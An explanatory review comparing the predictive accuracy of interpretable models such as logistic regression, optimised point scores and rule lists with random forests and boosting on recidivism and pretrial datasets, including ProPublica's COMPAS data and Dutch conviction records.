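# The accuracy of interpretable and black-box models on criminal-justice data

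## The prediction task, the data and the models compared

Criminal-justice risk assessment uses statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to commit a new crime, miss a court date or carry a weapon. Judges in the United States see these estimates when they decide on bail and sometimes on sentences, parole boards when they decide on release, and probation officers when they decide whom to supervise closely. The practice goes back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois parolees points for a list of traits and used the total to estimate their chance of violating parole. Most current tools still work in roughly this way. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one working system built on modern machine learning, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole.

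Researchers have spent some twenty years training far more complicated models on the same kind of records. Whether those models predict better matters because a defendant can check a short point score against his own record and contest a wrong entry, but cannot do so with an average of five hundred decision trees. If readable models predict as well, accuracy gives a court no reason to accept an unreadable one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) suggested a legal rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. If the unreadable models predict better, the choice is harder, since a simple model's extra errors would include people jailed needlessly and crimes that a better forecast might have prevented.

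### The task and the records

The inputs are mostly facts a clerk can look up, such as age, sex, the number and type of past arrests, and time served. Each method uses several thousand past cases with known outcomes to find the formula that best links inputs to outcome, then applies that formula to people not in those cases. Five datasets recur in the literature.

- US prisoners released in 1994: Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, used 33,796 people from 15 states, 59% of whom had a new arrest within three years.
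- Broward County, Florida: for *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), reporters at the news organisation ProPublica matched 7,214 defendants' scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, to their arrests over the next two years.
- Kentucky: Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, had about 250,000 pretrial records from 2009 to 2018, and counted a new charge only if it ended in a conviction (20.4% within two years).
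- Georgia: 25,835 people who left prison on parole between 2013 and 2015, 58% of whom reoffended within three years by the count in *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (2022).
- New York stop-and-frisk: Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice*, analysed police forms on 2.9 million street stops from 2008 to 2012, including 760,502 on suspicion of carrying a weapon.

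The Broward file is probably the most used of the five, but it contains too many reoffenders. ProPublica meant to keep only people with two full years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters applied this cut-off to people without a new arrest but mistakenly did not apply it to people with one. This left 998 surplus reoffenders in the file and raised the two-year rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%.

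Apart from the weapon, all these outcomes are records of what police and courts did. An arrest is an imperfect measure of an offence, because many crimes never lead to an arrest and police sometimes arrest people who did nothing. The National Institute of Justice, which released the Georgia file for a forecasting contest, warned in the contest notice, *Putting the results into context*, that bias can enter at or before arrest and compound at each later stage. This is why Wang and colleagues preferred convictions where they had them, though a conviction still starts with an arrest. Goel and colleagues chose "weapon found" partly because an officer has less discretion over whether a knife is there than over whether to make an arrest. But their records cover only the people whom officers decided to stop, and officers filled in the forms afterwards and in many cases may never have filled them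 in.

None of this biases a comparison between two models on the same data, since both predict the same outcome. But a flexible model (one that can fit curves and interactions without the analyst specifying them) might gain a point of accuracy by learning where the police patrol most, which would make it better at forecasting arrests but not crime.

### One defendant, five models

A hypothetical defendant in Broward County is a 22-year-old man with three prior offences, two of them misdemeanours, who was last charged eighteen months ago.

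Logistic regression gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the fitted model starts at −1.0, adds 0.25 for each prior offence, adds 0.3 for a man and subtracts 0.04 for each year of age over 18. The defendant's sum is −1.0 + 0.75 + 0.3 − 0.16 = −0.11, and his probability of a new arrest is 47%. (These weights are made up, and a real model might have fifty of them.)

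A small decision tree sorts him by yes-or-no splits. In an invented example, the first split separates people with more than two prior offences from the rest, and the next separates those under 30 from those older. He lands in a group of 150 past defendants, 90 of whom had a new arrest, so his predicted probability of a new arrest is 60%. CART, the classic method for growing such trees, picks the split that best separates the outcomes at each step without looking ahead, so it can miss a split that would have allowed a much better one later.

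The point score that Wang and colleagues published for Broward gives one point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more prior misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. The same kind of formula as in logistic regression, 1/(1 + e^(−(score − 2))), converts totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into probabilities of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The defendant scores two, so his predicted probability is 50%.

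A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first that applies determines the prediction. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the Broward file. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, then for anyone with more than three priors, and it predicts none for everyone else. The second rule applies to the defendant, so the output is a yes, with no probability attached. The output can change abruptly with age, and at 24, with the same record, he would get a no. People could have written these rules by hand, but a computer search chose them. The search minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each rule, and proves that no other list built from the same candidate conditions does better on the training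 data.

A random forest grows several hundred trees, each on a different random resample of the past cases, and averages their estimates. Five hundred trees might give the defendant risk estimates ranging from 10% to 95%, with an average of 53%. A person can read any single tree, but the average is very hard to follow because the defendant's age enters at thousands of splits, each time in combination with something else. Boosting, the other common flexible method, adds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and is no easier to trace.

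The logistic regression puts this man's risk below the 50% cut-off. The tree, the rule list and the forest put it above, and the point score puts it at exactly 50%. Models that are equally accurate over thousands of people can still give different predictions for the same person.

### Accuracy, error rates and AUC

ProPublica counted a COMPAS score of medium or high as a prediction of a new arrest. Scaled down from 7,214 people to 100, the results look like this:

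| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 28 | 17 | 45 |
| No new arrest | 18 | 37 | 55 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here 28 + 37 out of 100, or 65%. The true positive rate is the share of actual reoffenders whom the model flags: 28 of 45, or 62%. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom it flags anyway: 18 of 55, or 33%. A lower cut-off raises both rates together and a higher one lowers both, so two models are comparable on one rate only if they match on the other. (ProPublica's own summary figure of 61% is something else again, the share of flagged people who went on to a new arrest, 28 of 46.)

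Accuracy means little without the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens. In this table, a model that flags nobody is right 55% of the time. Barenstein found that correcting the Broward file barely changes the accuracy of COMPAS but raises the accuracy of flagging nobody to 64%.

When an outcome is rare, a more accurate model can be less useful. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 will commit a certain crime, a base rate of 1%. A model that flags nobody is 99% accurate but finds none of them. A model that finds 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 600 others is far more useful, but only 93.6% accurate. Real outcomes can be similarly rare. In the 1994 prisoner data, 0.7% had a new arrest for murder or manslaughter. In the 325,800 New York stops leading to a frisk or search that Angelino and colleagues used, officers found a weapon in 3.3%. A method that minimises error on such data will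 tend to predict "no" every time, so Angelino and colleagues resampled their training data to even out the two outcomes.

The usual remedy is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the share of all pairs of one person who reoffends and one who does not (45 × 55 = 2,475 pairs in the table) in which the model ranks the reoffender higher, with a tie counting half. A model that gives everyone the same score has an AUC of 0.5 at any base rate, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, so a gap of 0.02 between two models is not trivial in this field.

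The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The weakness of AUC, the area under this curve, is that it averages over cut-offs that no court would choose, so two models with the same AUC can differ at the cut-off a court would use. Zeng and colleagues therefore argue that models should be compared on the part of the curve where the decision will fall.

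All these figures have to be computed on people who were not in the training data, or a model could score well by memorising. The Georgia data came already split into 18,028 people for training and 7,807 for testing. More often, researchers use cross-validation. Angelino and colleagues split 6,907 Broward records into ten parts, called folds, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each fold had been the test set once. This gives ten results per method, which provide some idea of how much any one result depends on chance.

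### Two meanings of "black box"

Rudin describes two kinds of black box, functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that are proprietary. A random forest is the first kind, even when anyone can download it, and COMPAS is the second, because its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. COMPAS draws on a questionnaire of more than 130 items. Experts designed the model without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin judges from its documentation that it would be interpretable if published. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a linear regression.

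When a three-rule list predicts as accurately as COMPAS, the secret formula has added no accuracy, and a county that pays for the licence has reason to ask what it is getting. The match doesn't show whether complex models beat simple ones, because COMPAS is very likely a simple model itself. Testing that requires comparing simple models with complex ones, such as random forests or boosting, on the same people and the same inputs.

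### What counts as interpretable

Researchers also disagree about whether logistic regression is interpretable. Rudin groups it with rule lists among the "much simpler classifiers", but Wang and colleagues, with Rudin as one of the four authors, group it with random forests and boosting among the non-interpretable baselines. They used penalised versions, which shrink the weights to guard against overfitting, and they object to the number of terms left over. One of these versions sets many weights to zero, and it produced a short model on the Broward data. On the Kentucky data, the best model of this type kept too many inputs to be readable, so readability depended more on the fitted formula than on the method.

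Wang and colleagues grant that the field has no agreed definition of interpretability, and their own classification is open to challenge. The models they call interpretable include the explainable boosting machine, which fits a separate curve for each input and generally uses a great many inputs, and a model with 28 yes-or-no terms. A judge could work through a ten-term logistic regression faster than either. Zeng and colleagues were stricter and limited their point scores to eight terms, reasoning that people can keep only about that many things in mind at once.

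Any count of wins and losses between interpretable and black-box models depends on how logistic regression is classified, even if the accuracy figures stay the same. When it ties with a random forest, an interpretable model has matched a black box by Rudin's usage, but two black boxes have tied by Wang and colleagues' usage.

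## The view that ordinary regression is already as accurate

Most risk tools with statistical weights get those weights from logistic regression, so this is the method that random forests, boosting and neural networks have to beat. One group of researchers argues that they rarely do so on criminal records. A plain regression assumes that each further conviction multiplies the odds of reoffending by the same factor, whatever the person's age or sex. A flexible model doesn't assume this, and can learn on its own that a tenth conviction matters less than a first (a curve), or that a long record means something different at 20 and at 50 (an interaction). It should predict better only if the data contain such patterns and the regression leaves them out.

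Criminologists already know the main nonlinear effects. Risk rises steeply over the first few convictions and then levels off, and the effect of age isn't a straight line either. An analyst can include both in a regression by using the logarithm of the number of convictions and adding the square of age. A flexible method can then improve on the regression only by finding interactions, which defenders of regression expect to be small. It also has to learn everything from the data, including the curves the analyst could have supplied, so with a few thousand cases it will fit some noise. On this reasoning, the two methods should normally tie, and it's no surprise if the flexible one does slightly worse.

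### Comparisons before 2013

The parole scores of the 1920s gave every trait the same weight. Regression estimated the weights instead, and for decades it had no serious alternative. The first was neural networks in the 1990s, which pass the inputs through layers of intermediate sums and can approximate almost any curve.

Caulkins, Cohen and colleagues (1996), in *Predicting Criminal Recidivism*, tested neural networks on 3,508 people released from US federal prisons, with two years of follow-up, and found no gain in accuracy over conventional statistical models. Further checks suggested that the available variables held too little information to identify the people who would reoffend, although they were better for identifying those who would not. If that is right, a more complex model won't predict better, and progress will require better measurement and better theory about why people reoffend.

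Liu, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of Logistic Regression, Classification and Regression Tree, and Neural Networks Models*, followed 1,225 male prisoners in the UK for an average of 3.3 years after release. They predicted violent reconviction from the items of the HCR-20, a widely used checklist for judging the risk of violence. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 67% and AUC from 0.65 to 0.72 across logistic regression, CART and neural networks. The networks did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the sample was small and had few violent reconvictions, only a large advantage would have reached significance, so the study rules out a large gain but not a small one.

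The literature review in *Do machine learning methods outperform traditional statistical models in crime prediction?* describes the record on neural networks as mixed. It cites Palocsay and colleagues (2000), who found consistently higher accuracy and true positive rates for networks than for regression, and Brodzinski and colleagues (1994), who reported 99% accuracy for a network on 778 probationers. The 99% figure is so far above any other result on this task that it probably reflects the sample or the inputs more than the network.

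### Eleven methods on Dutch conviction records

*Which method predicts recidivism best?* (Tollenaar and van der Heijden, 2013) makes the fullest case for regression, comparing eleven methods on the Dutch national register of criminal cases. Tollenaar worked at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice, and the practical aim was a quick scoring tool for probation officers, who see only what the register contains. The existing Dutch tool closely resembled the British Offender Group Reconviction Scale, whose original version estimated reconviction from five facts about a person's past.

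The outcomes were three kinds of reconviction within four years. For any new conviction, they sampled 20,000 of the 159,298 adults found guilty in 2005, and 37.7% of the sample had one. For a new violent conviction among people convicted of violence, they used 20,000 cases, with a base rate of 22.4%. They trained on half of each sample and tested on the other half. For a new sexual conviction among people convicted of a sexual offence, they had fewer than 1,400 cases, with a base rate of about 5%, and used 30% of them for testing.

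The model of general reconviction used seven predictors: sex, age, age at first conviction, type of offence, country of birth, number of previous convictions, and a measure of how densely those convictions were packed into the person's criminal career. The other two models used more. Before fitting the models, the analysts took the logarithm of the number of previous convictions (with separate categories above ten) and added the square of age. In the fitted model, the weight on log(previous convictions + 1) is 0.97, so with the other inputs held fixed, a first previous conviction multiplies the odds of a new one by 2^0.97, or 1.96, and a ninth multiplies them by (10/9)^0.97, or 1.11. A regression on the raw count would have applied the same factor to both.

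Two of the eleven methods were classical, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. The latter is an older technique that also adds up weighted inputs, but derives the weights from how the averages of the two groups differ. The rest included a CART tree, two kinds of boosting, a neural network and multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which add curves and interactions to a regression automatically. Ten-fold cross-validation on the training data chose the settings for each method that had any. The AUCs on the test data for seven of the eleven were:

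| Method | Any reconviction | Violent | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.776 | 0.739 | 0.613 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.776 | 0.739 | 0.725 |
| MARS | 0.773 | 0.736 | 0.379 |
| Neural network | 0.773 | 0.720 | 0.673 |
| Boosting (AdaBoost) | 0.765 | 0.740 | 0.602 |
| Boosting with one-split trees | 0.710 | 0.671 | 0.524 |
| CART tree | 0.744 | 0.702 | 0.500 |

For general reconviction, no method beat the two classical ones on AUC. MARS had the highest accuracy, 72.9% against 72.8% for logistic regression, a difference of about ten people in a test set of 10,000. Flagging nobody would have been right 61.8% of the time. For violent reconviction, the best AUC was 0.741, 0.002 above logistic regression, and the best accuracy was 78.1%, two points above flagging nobody. Tollenaar and van der Heijden also measured calibration, or how closely the predicted probabilities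 match the observed frequencies, and the classical methods did well on this too. They chose between methods by averaging AUC, accuracy and one minus the root mean squared error (the typical gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1). On this combined score, logistic regression got 0.692 for general reconviction and MARS got 0.691.

The single CART tree did worse, with an AUC 0.032 lower. That gap is too large to be chance, since the standard error of an AUC in this range is about 0.005 with 10,000 test cases. So the Dutch results support the view that regression is as accurate as flexible methods, but they don't support the claim that any readable model is, at least if the readable model is a CART tree.

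The differences in the results for sexual reconviction are large but may mean little. Only 17 of the roughly 400 people in the test set, about 4%, were reconvicted. With 17 positive cases, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the gap of 0.11 between the two classical methods could easily be due to chance, as could most of the other gaps in that column. The training data included only about fifty reconvicted men, from whom the models had to estimate about thirty weights, so logistic regression probably overfitted.

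Tollenaar and van der Heijden concluded that the newer methods offered no real advantage once an analyst had suitably transformed the variables. They cautioned that their grids of settings might have missed the best version of a flexible method, and that the result might not hold for subgroups of offenders. They also thought all eleven methods were too weak to decide individual cases alone, because none was right much more than 70% of the time at the cut-off where reoffenders and non-reoffenders are equally likely to be misjudged.

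### Random forests and boosting on the same data

Richard Berk and Justin Bleich objected in 2013 that such comparisons had left out the strongest flexible methods, random forests and stochastic gradient boosting (which grows each new tree on a random part of the data). In *Optimizing predictive performance of criminal recidivism models using registration data*, Tollenaar and van der Heijden (2019) reused the same Dutch samples and added both methods, along with Bayesian additive regression trees, which sum many small trees. They also added two older datasets on people released from North Carolina prisons around 1978 and 1980, with roughly 1,500 training cases each.

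Their answer to Berk and Bleich was partly about method. They argued that most published comparisons had given regression the raw counts and ages, then credited the flexible model with finding curves that any careful statistician would have included. So they fitted a smooth curve for each continuous predictor on the training data, picked whichever of four standard transformations (logarithm, inverse, square or square root) came closest to straightening it, and checked the result on a second plot. They used the transformed predictors in the regressions and discriminant analyses.

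On general reconviction, the ROC curves of the different methods almost coincided. Bayesian trees beat logistic regression by so little that the two researchers thought the lead might vanish in another test sample. On violent reconviction, gradient boosting had a similarly tiny lead on some measures. Discriminant analysis did best overall on the 1978 North Carolina data, although Bayesian trees were about one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression at some cut-offs. On the 1980 data, no method got above an AUC of 0.67, and random forests, boosting and Bayesian trees all ranked people slightly worse than regression did. Random forests gave poorly calibrated probabilities throughout, and a standard correction did not fix them.

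A logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero predicted sexual reconviction best, by a wide margin on most measures. Gradient boosting improved on the unpenalised regression but stayed well behind the penalised one. This ranking depends on the same 17 men, so it deserves little trust. It does fit the explanation that the original regression had too many inputs for its data, because a method that removed inputs helped more than methods that could combine them in new ways.

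Tollenaar and van der Heijden also tried to beat their own models with Auto-WEKA, a program that searches across many algorithms and settings. They ran it for 72 hours on each of the three Dutch datasets. It found no improvement, and on all three it selected logistic regression with a small penalty.

The same paper found one exception, in models that predict when a person will reoffend rather than whether he will do so within four years. On the 1978 North Carolina data, boosted trees clearly outperformed every other method, including Cox regression, the standard model for such data. They led by less on the 1980 data, and on the Dutch data the gains were tiny or absent. The two researchers therefore advised trying both approaches on each new dataset, a weaker position than their 2013 conclusion.

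### Two predictors in Broward County

The best-known evidence for simple regression is a test of COMPAS that Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College published in January 2018, using ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida. They drew 1,000 defendants at random and asked people recruited online to predict whether each would reoffend within two years, based on a short description of the defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their pooled predictions were about as accurate as COMPAS.

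The paper that compared COMPAS with amateur volunteers also tested regressions. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a logistic regression on the seven facts the volunteers had seen was 66.6% accurate, against 65.4% for COMPAS. A regression on only age and the number of previous convictions performed almost identically to COMPAS. In Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), Farid added that more complicated algorithms never did better than those two predictors.

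Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) contrasted the two predictors with the more than one hundred pieces of information that COMPAS uses. Equivant, which owns COMPAS, disputed this in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, writing that most of the 137 items Dressel and Farid had counted measure a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, equivant put the number of real predictors at six, and Dressel and Farid answered that two still predicted as well. The correction makes the finding less surprising, since two predictors matched six rather than more than a hundred. It also confirms that COMPAS is a small model, so the tie was between two simple models.

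The company's complaint that the study lacked an independent validation sample has some merit. Dressel and Farid trained their regression on Broward defendants and tested it on other Broward defendants, whereas the recidivism score in COMPAS had been in use since 2000. A model fitted to local records should have a small advantage over one whose weights were already set.

Several replies defended algorithms against the comparison with amateurs. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, pointed out that COMPAS beat individual volunteers and tied only with groups of twenty. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and again found a near tie on the Broward data, where people were 64% accurate, COMPAS 65% and their own logistic regression 68%. People did clearly worse than the regression on three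 other sets of cases, two of which included ten further risk factors, such as employment and substance use. In the set where 9% of people returned to prison, the half that the regression ranked riskiest included 80% of those who returned, against 74% for the existing risk tool and 58% for the volunteers. The extra factors improved the regression's ranking but barely helped the volunteers. This is good evidence that regression can use richer information, though the study included no flexible model that might have used it better.

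Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, supplied that comparison for Broward almost in passing. He wanted to show that statistical models give more reliable probabilities than crowds do, and to that end he fitted both a logistic regression and gradient boosted trees to the same seven predictors. He repeated the test on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 defendants each, which gave these 95% intervals:

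| | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.0–70.3% | 0.694–0.751 | 0.203–0.222 |
| Boosted trees | 65.7–71.0% | 0.705–0.764 | 0.196–0.217 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. Boosting is ahead in every column, by about 0.7 points of accuracy and 0.012 of AUC at the interval midpoints. When Bansak instead kept the 1,000 defendants from the original study as a fixed test set and varied the training data, the gap in AUC almost disappeared. The boosted trees relied most on age and the number of prior charges, followed by the current charge, which helps explain why a regression on age and priors does so well.

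### What the argument depends on

In the Dutch studies, the regression performed well after people who knew the field had prepared it. They knew from earlier research that the effect of convictions levels off and that age needs a squared term, and in 2019 they checked every continuous predictor for further curves. By contrast, *Do machine learning methods outperform traditional statistical models in crime prediction?* deliberately compares a tuned neural network with the simplest additive regression, which has no curves or interactions. If a network is more accurate in such a comparison, the only reason may be that the regression lacks a logarithm.

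There is less evidence for the assumption about interactions. In earlier work, Tollenaar and van der Heijden tried the obvious interactions by hand (sex with age, age with previous convictions, sex with previous convictions), and adding them tended to make cross-validated performance worse. Three pairs are a small share of the possible combinations. Their boosted trees provide stronger evidence, because they could combine up to nine splits and found almost nothing extra in the same data. Tollenaar and van der Heijden therefore recommend fitting the regression first, then boosting as a flexible check, and keeping the regression if boosting doesn't improve on it. The check takes little effort and covers patterns that nobody thought to look for.

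Preparing variables by hand also becomes impractical when there are many of them. Tollenaar and van der Heijden used five datasets, all with few variables by modern standards, and they expect flexible methods to be more convenient once there are hundreds of continuous predictors, since nobody will plot and transform each one. Justice agencies that link their files to health, housing or employment records could have that many, but a probation officer working from a conviction register will not.

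Recent work has not settled which side is right. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (2025), which predicts reconviction within three years from a national conviction database, selected every algorithm that had produced a best-performing model in the studies it reviewed. The five algorithms included a random forest, linear discriminant analysis and two versions of the generalised linear model, the family to which logistic regression belongs. Older methods therefore still perform best in some comparisons, though the selection doesn't show by how much.

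Defenders of regression also have an argument that does not depend on accuracy. Random forests, boosting and neural networks all use random numbers in training, so two runs on the same data can put the same person in different risk categories, whereas a logistic regression has one solution. Tollenaar and van der Heijden consider this a reason to prefer regression for individual decisions when accuracy is equal, although they note that growing more trees reduces the variation.

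The prepared regression is still not simple to read. The Dutch model of general reconviction has seven predictors but 21 weights and a constant, and it includes a squared age, a logarithm and a square root. One weight has an unexpected sign, so that people first convicted at a later age appear slightly more likely to reoffend. Tollenaar and van der Heijden attribute this to the conviction-density measure, which already includes the length of the criminal career. A defendant with a calculator could reproduce his score, but he would have trouble telling which part of his record had raised it.

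## The view that optimised point scores and rule lists match black-box models

The most readable model in the Dutch comparison, the CART tree, had an AUC 0.032 lower than that of logistic regression. Rudin and various collaborators argue that such losses arise because older methods of building short models take shortcuts, and that a short model can usually match a black box if a computer searches directly for the best one.

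Rudin writes that trees grown one split at a time, as in CART, might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Point scores have usually come from a different shortcut, fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights to whole numbers. Suppose a regression gives a weight of 1.4 to having five or more prior arrests and 0.4 to each of three other facts. Rounding turns these weights into 1, 0, 0 and 0. Anyone for whom all three smaller facts hold loses the 1.2 that they contributed to the score, almost as much as the largest original weight.

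Shortcuts also make a bad result hard to interpret. If a small CART tree predicts poorly, an analyst can't tell whether CART missed a good small tree or none exists. Rudin's group proposes defining exactly what counts as a good model (few errors and few terms), then searching for the best model by that definition.

### SLIM, a search for the best short point score

The group's method for point scores is SLIM, short for Supersparse Linear Integer Model. A SLIM score adds up whole-number points and predicts a new arrest if the total exceeds a threshold. Zeng and colleagues chose the points and the threshold to minimise this quantity, where N is the number of people in the training data:

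(W⁺ × missed arrests + W⁻ × false alarms) / N + C₀ × number of terms + ε × sum of the points, ignoring signs

The weights W⁺ and W⁻ set how much each kind of error counts, and they always add up to 2. If both are 1, the first part is the share of wrong predictions. If W⁺ is 1.8 and W⁻ is 0.2, missing a future arrest counts nine times as much as a false alarm, and the search will favour a score that flags more people.

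C₀ is the penalty for each term in the score. At 0.01, a sixth term would have to correct the predictions for at least 1% of people to be included. Zeng and colleagues set C₀ so low that SLIM would never give up a correct prediction to remove a term. Instead, they limited scores to at most eight terms, with points between −10 and 10 and a threshold between −100 and 100. The last part, ε, is tiny and only breaks ties. For example, a score that gives two points for each of two facts makes the same predictions as one that gives one point for each and has a lower threshold, and ε makes the search choose the smaller numbers.

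Minimising this is much harder than fitting a logistic regression. In a regression, a small change in a weight changes the objective a little, so a program can improve the weights step by step. That does not work with the number of errors, which stays the same until a change in a weight moves somebody across the threshold. There are also about 10^19 ways to pick eight of this study's 48 predictors and give each a nonzero whole number from −10 to 10. SLIM uses integer programming, which rules out whole blocks of candidate scores by proving that none can beat the best one found so far. Zeng and colleagues ran the solver for four hours on each problem, kept 500 of the scores it found, and re-optimised the points in each while holding its predictors fixed. The published scores are the best this procedure found, and may not be the best possible.

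Their score for any new arrest within three years of release has five lines:

| Fact about the prisoner | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +2 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +2 |
| Any prior arrest for a misdemeanour | +1 |
| No prior arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or older at release | −1 |

The point score predicts an arrest if the total is above 1. A 45-year-old with six prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, gets 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so it predicts an arrest. If none of the six had been for a misdemeanour, the total would be 1 and it would predict no arrest.

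The score is equivalent to three rules. It flags people aged 18 to 24 with any prior arrest, people aged 25 to 39 with at least five prior arrests, and people aged 40 or over with at least five prior arrests including a misdemeanour. A defence lawyer could see at once that a single old misdemeanour decides the outcome for many older prisoners, and could question whether it should.

On prisoners who were not in the training data, the score flagged 76.6% of those who had a new arrest and 44.5% of those who did not. Since 59% had a new arrest, its accuracy was about 68%, nine points better than predicting an arrest for everyone. At a similar cut-off, a CART tree with at most eight leaves flagged 79.1% and 47.9%, which is also about 68% accuracy, so the optimised score was no more accurate than CART for this outcome at this cut-off. A short logistic regression with five terms reached about 65%.

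### Six outcomes for prisoners released in 1994

SLIM's advantage appears at other cut-offs and on rarer outcomes. Zeng and colleagues predicted six outcomes for the 33,796 prisoners released in 1994: any arrest, and arrests for drug offences, general violence, domestic violence, sexual violence and fatal violence. The 48 predictors were yes-or-no facts from arrest and prosecution records, such as "served six months or less" or "first arrested at 17 or younger". All nine methods used the same predictors, and a rerun with continuous predictors changed most results little. The records contain no employment history, almost nothing on education, and a valid entry on drug treatment for fewer than 14% of prisoners. The analysts left out race, and found that adding it changed the AUC of most methods by about 1% or less.

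They held out a third of the prisoners for testing and chose each method's settings by five-fold cross-validation on the rest. They also trained each method with 19 different pairs of error costs, so that some models flagged many people and others few. The 19 results trace out a ROC curve, so SLIM's AUC summarises 19 short scores, of which a court would pick one.

The table gives the test AUC for five of the nine methods. Ridge is a logistic regression whose penalty shrinks the weights but sets none to zero, so it keeps all 48 predictors.

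| Outcome (share of prisoners) | SLIM | Ridge | Boosting | Random forest | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest (59.0%) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Drug offence (20.0%) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| General violence (19.1%) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Domestic violence (3.5%) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Sexual violence (3.0%) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
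| Fatal violence (0.7%) | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SLIM is nearly as accurate as the best methods in the table. It comes within 0.02 of the best method on every outcome except fatal violence, where boosting leads it by 0.08. That gap rests on about 80 arrests in the test set, so its true size is very uncertain. SLIM's results are strong for a model with at most eight terms, given that boosting uses hundreds or thousands of trees. But SLIM never beats boosting or ridge in any row, and it usually trails both by about 0.01.

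The random forest, a black-box model, fell to 0.64 on domestic violence and 0.50 on fatal violence. Ridge regression did well throughout, which supports the case for plain regression, though a defendant could hardly check a formula with 48 weights.

The readable methods that most analysts would have used in 2015 did lose accuracy. CART was 0.05 behind the best methods on any arrest and close to guessing on the rare outcomes. C5.0, which also grows trees step by step, reached 0.72 on any arrest, but only with trees too large to read. It scored 0.50 on the three rarest outcomes. For most of the problems, the researchers could not get a C5.0 model with eight or fewer rules or leaves. CART limited to eight leaves scored 0.66 on any arrest and 0.50 on everything else.

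A short logistic regression did fairly well, so comparing only these trees with boosting would exaggerate the accuracy lost by using a readable model. Penalised regression that sets many weights to zero, limited to eight terms, had AUCs of 0.70, 0.71, 0.70, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.60 on the six outcomes, in the order of the table. SLIM's AUCs were at most 0.03 higher. Direct optimisation was therefore much more accurate than the trees but only slightly more accurate than a short regression.

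Zeng and colleagues suggest that the trees failed because they grow greedily, choosing one split at a time, and that better-optimised trees might not have the problem. When 3% of people have the outcome, no single question picks out a group in which most people have it, so a greedy method may find no useful split and predict "no" for everyone. Penalising missed cases more heavily should help, and it did help boosting and regression, but it had little effect on C5.0.

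The training results suggest that overfitting explains CART's poor performance at least as well as greedy growth does. On sexual violence, CART's AUC was 0.84 on the training data but 0.51 on the test data, so its splits had fitted noise. SLIM's AUC on the same outcome was 0.71 in training and 0.70 in testing, because a model with eight terms has little room to overfit. Its advantage over CART may therefore come as much from the limit on its size as from its search method.

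The same researchers trained a falling rule list, in which the risk declines from each rule to the next, to show that rules can work when an algorithm optimises them as a whole. The first rule covers prisoners aged 18 to 24 with five or more prior arrests, of whom 83% had a new arrest. The last covers everyone left over, of whom 21% had a new arrest. But the researchers did this only for arrests of any kind, the outcome on which step-by-step trees had performed best, so the test provides little evidence about rare outcomes.

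*Falling Trees* (2026) compares two newer methods for building decision trees, GRAVITree and SORTeD, on the National Institute of Justice's recidivism data and the COMPAS data, among others. On the institute's data, GRAVITree missed 13.0% of the positive cases and SORTeD 16.1%, a difference larger than the reported spread of either figure. On the COMPAS data, GRAVITree missed 38.3% and SORTeD 39.3%, too close to separate. If the two methods flagged similar numbers of people, how an algorithm builds a readable tree can still matter on this kind of data.

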